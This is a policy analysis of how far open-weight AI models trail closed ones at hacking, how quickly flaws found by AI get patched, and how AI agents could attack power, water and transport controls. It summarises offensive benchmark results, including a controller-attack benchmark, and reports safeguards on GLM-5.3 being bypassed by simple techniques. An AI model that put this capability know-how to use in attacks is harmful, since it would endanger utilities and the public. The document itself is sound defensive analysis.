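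Kimi K3 was further behind at building exploits. AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University that gives a model 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 component and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. The most serious outcome is an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, whereas the leading US models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

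A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, supports this picture. It describes Kimi K3 as much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long tasks, but reports that Kimi K3 produced no verified solution to any challenge in FrontierCyber, a harder set.

CAISI called its results preliminary, and they came from only a few tests, but they show that open-weight models had not matched the April jumps within three months. Researchers cannot measure the full lag until open-weight models catch up.

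### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived". They reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and was judging its own forecast, so a comparison by a government institute is more persuasive.

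AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new cyber ranges that were better defended than "The Last Ones". Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company planned to publish the model's weights on 4 November. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

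| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus software and other basic protection | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded, reaching step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 attempts succeeded, reaching step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside, with no passwords and one deliberately weak website to attack. The machines inside have up-to-date patches | 1 of 10 attempts succeeded | No attempt succeeded, and the best reached step 21 of 23 |
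| Zero Energy | A well-protected network with no planted way in | None of 12 attempts succeeded | None of 12 attempts succeeded |

The lag was about four and a half months to the launch, or nearly five to the planned publication of the files. The later date matters more for security because Moonshot controlled the model's use until then.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. A model with a true success rate of one in five would succeed three or more times in about a third of ten-attempt tests. The tie on Zero Energy is even less informative, since two models that differ greatly in skill can both fail a test that is too hard for them. AISI's conclusion therefore rests mainly on the first two ranges. AISI also did not test exploit-building, where Kimi K3 had been furthest behind in July.

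Each successful run of Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, the total cost per success was about $140 on average for Doing Life and about $420 for the advanced version, which the model completed only once. Both amounts are small compared with what a criminal could demand from a company. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused no requests.

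### Why Epoch AI's estimate is longer

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skill. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skill, had reached the level the best closed models were at that much earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Epoch AI's estimate does not contradict AISI's July result of almost seven months for GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones". It looks longer than AISI's December result partly because the two organisations assessed different models, and Epoch AI published a week before Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tests probably matter too. Epoch AI's June index combined many tests of exploit development, while AISI's December comparison covered attacks on whole networks. If open-weight models are still weaker at developing exploits, an index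 that gives exploits more weight will show a longer lag.

A lag of six or seven months in August puts GLM-5.3 at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers had described GLM-5.3 as similar to Mythos Preview because it could build complete exploits on its own. Both accounts can be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work but succeeds less often. A software maker can't use either comparison to work out exactly how long it has, because some attacks became possible with an open-weight model in August while others required a better model.

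### Fixed and rolling leads

A fixed lead ends when rivals reach a given level of capability. Mythos 5's fixed lead over open-weight models ended in the autumn on the skills that AISI tested. A rolling lead continues after that, because the leading developer has moved on to a better model by the time its rivals catch up.

By the autumn, OpenAI had newer models. On 1 December, AISI published results for two of them on Zero Energy, the range on which Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had both failed. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary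 customer would not get the same help.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to reach this level too, probably in 2027. If the leading developers keep improving their models, they will again have better ones by then.

A fixed lead matters most for flaws already present in installed software. Suppose a pump controller contains 100 flaws, and Mythos 5 can find 30 of them. Once an open-weight model can find the same 30, attackers can start exploiting any that remain. The maker's access to a newer model does not postpone that date. The newer model might find 20 more flaws, but the maker would have to repair those before open-weight models could find them too.

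Publishing a fix can end the lead on a flaw even sooner. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

A rolling lead is more useful for flaws in new code. As long as a software maker gets each new model, it can check every version before release with a model several months ahead of the best open-weight one, and remove most of the flaws attackers could find on the first day. Attackers' models will keep improving while customers use that version, so this protection is strongest for software that its maker updates often.

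Cloud services and browsers fit that description, but operational technology usually does not. Operators of pumps and rail signals therefore depend mainly on fixed leads. A better model next year will help them find more old flaws, but it will not give them more time to install fixes for the ones already found.

Organisations that get a model late have less of either kind of lead. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, was testing Mythos 5 by September. If Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on schedule, ENISA's lead from Mythos 5 lasted only about two months on the skills AISI tested, though its access to GPT-6 Astra kept it ahead. A water utility with no early access had no lead, but it can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro too if it has the staff and computers to use it.

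### What could shorten the lead

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, could shorten the lead, but it may work less well for hacking than for other skills. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested this as a reason for Kimi K3's weak exploit scores in July. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival collecting Claude's answers gets few examples of advanced exploits.

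Some evidence fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January, less than its estimate for hacking. Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of general ability. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro failed every attempt at Zero Energy. An open-weight model's general ranking could therefore be a very poor guide to how dangerous it is.

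But a longer lag in one area does not prove that filters caused it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, a subject no developer has a security reason to block. If filters do slow rivals down, the delay may not be long, since Moonshot moved from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro in just over three months by training the same model further.

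A better harness can shorten the lead without any new model. In the spring, AgentFlow and Provos used such harnesses to find previously unknown flaws with open-weight models. Users of closed models can improve their harnesses too, so better harnesses do more to end fixed leads than rolling ones. An attacker with an older model may reach last spring's level sooner, but a defender with a newer model and an equally good harness is still ahead.

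Lower running costs help weaker models because attackers can afford more attempts. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, it would have about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in nine independent attempts, which is close to the best closed models' success rate in a single attempt.

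Repeated attempts work much better in a test than in a real network, where each failure may alert the staff. They are also little use for tasks the model cannot do at all, such as the most serious exploits, which Kimi K3 never built. Repetition is most dangerous where an attacker can fail without being noticed, for example by practising on a copy of a program before touching the victim's network.

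### What could lengthen it

If AI speeds up AI research, the developer with the best model may gain the most and pull further ahead. Open-weight developers can also use published models for their research, but these would usually be weaker. The difference in skill could widen even if the lag in months does not grow.

AISI's measurements show how this could happen. It estimates how long a hacking task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Sonnet 4.5, these were tasks that would take an expert about 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Data on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

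When the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model five months ahead can complete tasks about twice as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, a model with the same lead could complete tasks more than three times as long. A defender checking new code would then have a bigger advantage, but a waterworks would still have only five months to patch an old flaw.

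AISI does not know whether the April jumps were the start of a faster trend. Both models completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure them accurately. AISI also keeps results comparable over time by limiting how much text a model may process on each task, so the results understate what the newest models can do.

Unreleased models could make the real lead longer than the published estimates, which count from release dates. OpenAI already had a version of Astra in early August, when it delayed the release because of the model's hacking ability. Four months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro still could not break into Zero Energy. Rivals also cannot distil a model they cannot query. However, this kind of lead belongs almost entirely to the developer, and it helps a power company only if the developer uses the model to repair software the company runs, or lets someone else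 do so.

The size of open-weight models may also delay some attackers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far too many to run on an ordinary computer. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match frontier models. A criminal who does not want to wait can rent the larger model from a hosting company, but the company may notice what the criminal is doing with it. A state can buy its own machines to run the larger model.

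### Skill in tests and attacks in practice

These studies measure what a model can do in a simulated network. AISI's ranges had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, and every range except Zero Energy had a planted way in. Attackers may need longer than the measured lag to use a new open-weight model successfully against real organisations, especially those with a security team on duty.

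By September, software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning in June, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

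The delay might mean that criminals are slow to adopt new tools, or that defenders have fixed enough flaws in time. It is weaker evidence about states preparing for a future conflict, because an intruder like Volt Typhoon tries to avoid causing incidents that victims would notice. The November observation also came a day before Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's files, so it was too early to show what attackers would do with them.

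## Whether flaws found early are repaired before attackers can use them

Researchers in 2026 measured a lead of about five months, which protects a pumping station only if the repair reaches it within that time. Records from that year show that reporting, patching and installation fell far behind the discovery of flaws.

### What became of the flaws Glasswing found

Anthropic announced on 22 May that Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but it did not say how many the partners had fixed in total. It did report that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches. Such repairs are the easiest kind, because a company that finds a flaw in its own program needs nobody's permission to fix it.

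Anthropic has published a fuller record of a separate effort, in which it uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and reports the results to the software's maintainers. Its public dashboard shows how many findings have reached each stage (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) preserved some of the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list.

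| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (serious ones only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Not counted | Not counted |

Between the May and November counts, the models found about 15,000 more possible flaws while maintainers released 532 patches, or one patch for every 28 new findings. The backlog clearly grew, although the two totals are not quite comparable because May's covers only Mythos Preview and November's also covers other Claude models.

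Some of the backlog was with Anthropic and its outside contractors. The contractors had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, or bugs that a maintainer would probably not bother to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real ones were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms.

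In May, Anthropic had good reason to expect more patches, because maintainers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most of that time remained. The 90 days ran out in August for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that batch, they would cover only 39% of it. The true share may be a little higher, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release quietly and because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

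Writing the patch doesn't seem to be the main delay. Maintainers who patched a serious flaw took two weeks on average, but several told Anthropic that they were badly short of people, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Businesses using Claude Security, a product for checking one's own code, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used Opus 4.7, which anybody could buy, so having control of the code mattered more to them than having the best model.

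In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that he found the May figures suspicious. He objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic does publish a ledger of individual findings, but reveals what each one is only after the disclosure period ends.

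At the end of the summer, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) checked that ledger against the dashboard for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Because Claude overrated severity, fewer repairs are urgent than its ratings suggest, but someone has to spend time working out which ones.

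Nobody in this process counts installed patches, and industrial equipment can require several more steps before installation. The published findings include serious flaws in open62541, a free software library that industrial devices use to exchange data. After the maintainers fix the library, every vendor that built it into a controller must issue an update, and every plant with that controller must find a time to install it.

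### How quickly owners install patches

Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, after a patch came out, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8% were still unfixed after a year.

More recent counts also show that some systems are slow to get fixes. The hosting company Falcon Internet cites figures from the security firm Defiant on a dangerous flaw in WordPress, the popular website software. In mid-August 2026, about 18% of sites with an affected version still lacked the fix, although WordPress had pushed it out automatically. Automatic updates can fail unnoticed if a file permission is wrong. In July, according to a report reproduced in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*, over 800 of nearly 10,000 internet-facing SharePoint servers lacked patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

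Some owners have no patch to install because the vendor has stopped updating their software. Shadowserver is a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure machines. In March, its *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) reported that about 227,000 of those web servers were too old even for Microsoft's paid extended updates.

Operators patch operational technology more slowly. In *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (2017), Wang, Li and colleagues followed more than 100,000 industrial devices visible from the internet. Fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. The study is old and excludes controllers that operators had properly hidden from the internet. Operators may take longer to patch those controllers because they are harder to reach and seem less at risk.

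Attackers can exploit a flaw well before owners who patch at the usual pace have fixed it. On 28 April, the makers of cPanel, a program for managing web servers, patched a flaw that let outsiders in as administrators. Censys' *April 30 Advisory* (2026) cites reports of attempts to exploit unpatched servers on the day of the patch. SecurityWeek reported that within days Shadowserver had seen about 44,000 internet addresses behaving like hijacked cPanel machines.

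### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The security practitioner Sanabria points out that it also runs the settings pages of many old routers, storage devices and other appliances. A waterworks may therefore depend on PHP without its staff knowing. In 2026, security researchers used AI to find a way for an outsider to take over a PHP server without a password.

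According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer fixing something else in 2024 saw signs of the underlying problem, which was that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request hit the memory limit at the wrong moment. Nobody knew how to turn this into an attack. Each possible fix risked breaking other software, the security team could not agree on one, and the work stalled for months at a time. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

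The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme and reported a working takeover exploit on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. Anthropic's Mythos had scanned PHP earlier in the year, but the PHP Foundation credits the later reports with showing how serious the problem was.

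From then on, the foundation's security staff worked on little else, and it still took 71 days from Calif's report to the public patch. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how, during part of that time, the biggest hosting companies received the fix in secret so that much of the web would be safe before attackers could study it. The secret held until 20 October, when the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. A developer finished the job on four hours' sleep, and the PHP project released the patches on 21 October, a day early.

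Someone else may already have known about the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to use them to 17 October. Whittaker thinks the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. OpenAI maintains that AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Nothing public contradicts this, since no known attack predates August, but a careful intruder would have left little evidence.

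The widespread break-ins that had been feared did not happen that week. By 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen none succeed, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Japanese banks still took services offline, and that makers of network equipment such as Cisco and Fortinet had to check their own products.

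On 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described the first confirmed break-ins. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 on decoy servers set up to be easy to exploit. Two days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government. Such early claims call for caution because Palo Alto Networks had just withdrawn its statement that PHP2Shell was behind an attack on a European agency.

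It is hard to judge how much of this good result came from the head start. Hosting companies had time to patch, but the flaws were also unusually difficult to exploit, and Sanabria found that none of the publicly circulating exploits worked. The security company Trail of Bits had a reliable exploit and kept it private. The cPanel flaw did far more damage in its first week, probably because it was much easier to exploit. Whittaker judges that defenders were lucky, and Irei (2026) was still asking in December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether the industry had overreacted.

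The repair is also unfinished. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, so the twelve-year-old router in a pumping station will probably stay unpatched unless somebody replaces it. Another flaw became public two days after the October patches. Four weeks later, on 19 November, PHP's developers were still preparing updates for it, according to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026).

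### Whether attackers would have found the same flaws

If no attacker would ever have found the PHP flaw, publishing the fix increased the risk to everyone who has not yet installed it. Two 2017 studies estimated how often different people independently find the same flaw, and their estimates differed.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and checked which of the flaws had since become public. On average, a flaw remained undisclosed for 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter became public in less than 18 months, while another quarter remained undisclosed for more than nine and a half years. In any one year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws.

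In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that someone else finds 15% to 20% of flaws within a year of the first discovery. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

Much of the difference comes from what each study could observe. The RAND researchers saw a rediscovery only if the second finder made the flaw public, so they missed rediscoveries by spy agencies or criminals who kept quiet. Herr and his co-authors studied famous programs that many people search for flaws, some of them for rewards. Far fewer people search a specialised pump controller, so judging by that alone, its rediscovery rate should be closer to RAND's.

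If rediscovery is equally likely at any time of year, RAND's rate implies that, during a five-month lead, attackers would find about 2% of the flaws defenders had already found. At a rate of 20% a year, they would find about 9%. At either rate, a defender would spend most of the lead repairing flaws that nobody was about to use.

Both studies measured rediscovery by humans, but AI probably makes it more common because similar models tend to find the same flaws. The PHP flaws had existed for more than a decade, yet Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them.

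These cases suggest that a long backlog is dangerous in itself, because the longer a confirmed flaw goes unreported, the more likely it is that an attacker with a newer model finds it too. They can't replace the old percentages, though. Calif was working inside OpenAI's own programme, and PHP is a single, dramatic example. Most of Anthropic's findings are still secret, so outsiders can't tell what share of them others have found.

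### Whether the flaws can run out

People who hope early access will give defenders a lasting advantage assume that a program contains a limited number of flaws and that defenders can remove most of them. Fixing 45 flaws leaves attackers only five to find if the program had 50, but it hardly changes their chance of finding one if the program had 5,000.

Researchers can estimate the total number of flaws in a program from the overlap between two searches, a method biologists use to estimate fish populations. The estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the number of flaws found in both searches. If one company finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are the same, the estimated total is 100, of which 20 remain unknown to both. If only three were the same, the estimate would be 1,000. If the companies used similar AI models, the estimate would be too low, because similar models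 tend to find the same flaws and miss the same hard ones.

Firefox shows why software that passes an AI model's check may still contain flaws. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in version 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in version 148 with the weaker Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had been unable to detect most of the extra flaws, and a later model may find still more. The small number of flaws found in curl is evidence against this pattern, but curl has much less code than a browser.

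New code adds new flaws, and programmers now write it faster with AI. Old industrial equipment has an advantage because its software hardly changes. A controller from 2012, for example, has a set number of flaws that could in principle all be repaired, but only if its maker still issues patches.

### Discovery against patching

Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology built simple mathematical models of the race between attackers and defenders in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022). They varied how fast each side finds flaws, writes exploits, writes patches and installs them. They concluded that better discovery could help attackers more than defenders, and that automatic exploit-writing helps attackers more than automatic patch-writing helps defenders. They also found that installing patches faster could matter more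 than either.

A small example shows why. Its numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the difference between office systems and OT easy to see. Defenders find a flaw at month 0 and the maker releases a patch d months later. A share f of owners never install it. Among the others, the number still to patch halves every h months. At month t, once the patch is out, the share of systems still unpatched is

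f + (1 − f) × 2^(−(t − d)/h).

Suppose the patch takes two months (d = 2). Suppose also that 5% of office system owners never install it, and half of the rest do so within one month (h = 1). For operational technology (OT), 30% never install it, and half of the rest do so within a year (h = 12). Attackers catch up when their models can find the same flaw.

| When attackers catch up | Office systems still unpatched | OT still unpatched |
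|---|---|---|
| Month 5 | 17% | 89% |
| Month 10 | 5% | 74% |

Doubling the lead from five months to ten removes most of the remaining danger for offices but leaves about three-quarters of operational technology (OT) exposed. In this example, as in Lohn and Jackson's work, installing patches faster helps more than writing them faster. If AI wrote the patch instantly, 82% of OT would still be unpatched at month 5, compared with 79% if the patch took two months but operators installed it twice as fast.

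So far, the attackers in this example have waited for better models, but real attackers can learn of the flaw from the patch on the day it appears. If they do this every time and can exploit the flaw immediately, early search exposes unpatched systems from month 2. Without early search, attackers are assumed to find the flaw themselves at month 5, after which somebody notices the attacks and the maker releases a patch at month 7.

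Over the first 12 months, early search cuts the time during which attackers can use the flaw on an average office system from 3.6 months to 1.9, but raises it from 6.5 months to 8.3 on an average operational technology (OT) system. Most OT owners have not installed the patch by month 5, with or without early search, so publishing it at month 2 mainly gives attackers three extra months to use the flaw.

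Over a longer period the result for OT reverses. Early search spares every system the two months when attackers had the flaw and no patch existed. But the patch, which also alerts attackers to the flaw, arrives five months sooner, and a system that is never patched is exposed for those five months. If f is the share of systems never patched, the average change in exposure is f × 5 − 2 months. For OT that is 0.3 × 5 − 2 = −0.5, or about two weeks less exposure. The early losses take a little over three years to even out, so the longer-term gain is of little help to an operator who expects an attack next winter.

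The outcome depends heavily on how quickly patches are installed, and the OT figures above are pessimistic. If 30% of devices were patched after 60 days, the upper limit of what Wang and colleagues measured, and another 30% never would be, the half-life for the devices that are eventually patched would be about two and a half months. Verizon's figures imply that offices patch somewhat more slowly than the example assumes.

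| Assumed pace of installation | 12-month exposure with early search | Without early search |
|---|---|---|
| Office: h = 1 month, 5% never patch | 1.9 months | 3.6 months |
| Office at Verizon's pace: h = 1.6, 8% never patch | 2.9 months | 4.3 months |
| OT: h = 12, 30% never patch | 8.3 months | 6.5 months |
| OT at the fastest pace Wang's result allows: h = 2.5, 30% never patch | 5.4 months | 5.4 months |
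| Improved OT: h = 3, 10% never patch | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |

Offices gain under either set of figures. Operational technology (OT) breaks even at the faster pace and gains if most of the owners who never patch can be persuaded to start.

Even the office result could reverse if attackers were less likely to find the flaw on their own. The example assumes that they were certain to find it by month 5. If they would have found only half of such flaws, the average exposure without early search would halve to 1.8 months, and early search would no longer help. At the human rediscovery rates from 2017, early search would do clear harm. But the assumption that attackers exploit every patch on its first day is just as extreme in the other direction, as the PHP case showed. Whether early search helps depends on how often attackers find a flaw unaided compared with how often they succeed in exploiting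 its patch, and better models raise both.

The length of time an attacker can use a flaw unnoticed changes the result much more. The example assumes only two months of secret use before a patch appears, while the zero-days RAND studied survived for years. If an attacker could use the flaw unnoticed for two years, early search would eventually reduce the average OT system's exposure by nearly 16 months, even with 30% of owners never patching. This is the strongest argument for searching industrial software early, because an intruder preparing for a war has good reason to stay hidden.

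The maker can also try to give customers the patch before attackers learn of the flaw. Suppose a controller manufacturer delivers the patch privately at month 2 and the flaw stays secret until month 5. OT exposure over the year falls to 5.5 months, a month less than with no early search, and office exposure falls to about two weeks. PHP's developers did something similar with the large hosting companies, and the flaw stayed secret for almost as long as needed. Open-source projects find this difficult because anyone can read their changes. A manufacturer with a few hundred known customers has a better chance, provided that none of them leaks the secret and that they use the three months to install the patch. Operators who can shield the controller until it is patched also reduce their exposure, whenever the patch arrives.

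## What the best models add to attacks on power, water and transport

An unpatched pump controller endangers a town only if an attacker can reach it and knows what to change. The attacker usually has to enter the operator's office network, cross from there into the network that runs the equipment, and then make the equipment do something harmful. AI models are better at some of these steps than others, so testing a model on one step can give a very misleading picture of how well it would do the rest.

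A model that gets through each of the three steps half the time would complete the whole attack in one attempt out of eight. If a waterworks has connected its controller directly to the internet, the attacker only has to cause the harmful effect, and the same model would succeed half the time.

### Entering the office network

The evidence is strongest for office networks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the range as an imitation of the office network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, so despite its name it has nothing to do with power supply. The result suggests that these models could help attackers break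 into a power company's office network, but the range did not test whether they could control its circuit breakers.

Much less capable attackers can break into weakly protected office networks. CAISI reported that even the open-weight Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that people with little technical knowledge can now have an AI agent write and run scripts they could not write themselves. RAND's researchers also saw one model continue from where a different model had stopped, which saved time and money. A utility that only partly cleans up after a break-in may therefore make the next one easier.

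*The Offensive Frontier* (August 2026), from the consulting firm Booz Allen, similarly reports that a leading frontier model could carry out every stage of an intrusion on a real network by itself. It adds that testing models in isolation understates the risk, which fits what AgentFlow and Provos showed about harnesses.

### Crossing into the industrial network

AISI built a range called "Cooling Tower" to simulate a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model starts with access to the network and has to get through ordinary office computers to reach the control system. As in "The Last Ones", nobody defends the network.

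Mythos Preview failed this test in April. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the office part, so its failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 also failed in the office part.

In May, AISI announced that a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. Even so, the change was large, and the model is now well past the four steps at which Mussington wanted governments to start deploying defences.

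The completions came from a new version of a model that AISI had already tested, not from a new release. An operator reassured by the April result would have been wrong within weeks. AISI also thought recent models would probably do even better with more computing power than it allowed them. The May result seems to be the latest for "Cooling Tower", since AISI's December comparisons used office networks.

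Booz Allen tested AI models on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory in October. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). They took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network.

A perfect score could mean that the models were very good or that the laboratory was easy to attack. Booz Allen also sells cyber security services, so it has an interest in alarming results. Still, the experiment goes further than "Cooling Tower" in one respect, because the models had real equipment to move.

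The 16-minute crossing matters more to operators that can respond to intruders quickly. SecurityBrief cites a Dragos estimate that ransomware intruders spend an average of 42 days in industrial environments. A small utility that takes six weeks to notice an intruder is little worse off if the crossing takes 16 minutes instead of two days. A power company whose security team could respond within an hour is much worse off, because the intruder may reach the controllers before anyone has read the first alarm.

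### Causing a chosen physical effect

"Cooling Tower" could not measure how well a model handles controllers if the model never reached them. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead gave AI agents a network connection to a real industrial controller and asked them to push a simulated plant into a harmful state, such as an overfull tank or an overheated process.

The researchers tested five models on four commercial controllers and four simulated processes, with three attempts at every combination, for a total of 240 runs. Each agent received a description of the process and some live readings from it, but not the controller's program or information about which stored values affected the plant. An attempt succeeded only if the plant stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds. The researchers judged this from separate recordings and ignored the agents' claims.

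| Furthest point | Runs that got at least this far, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value in the controller | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Pushed the process into an abnormal state for a few seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most failures happened at two stages. In 98 runs, the agent never learned to communicate with the controller. In another 62, it changed a relevant value but could not hold the plant in the harmful state, often because the control program counteracted the change.

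All but one of the agents that could read data could also change it, so permission was hardly an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues had deliberately set up the controllers to accept changes, but Peterson's estimate suggests that many real controllers accept them just as readily.

Attackers on the internet nevertheless seem to read data from industrial devices much more often than they try to change it. Between September and November 2025, the security firm Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated read requests to 14,426 internet addresses. All the attempts to change data came from one machine, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). If changing a value is about as easy as reading one, most of the people running these scans either did not want to cause harm or did not know what to change.

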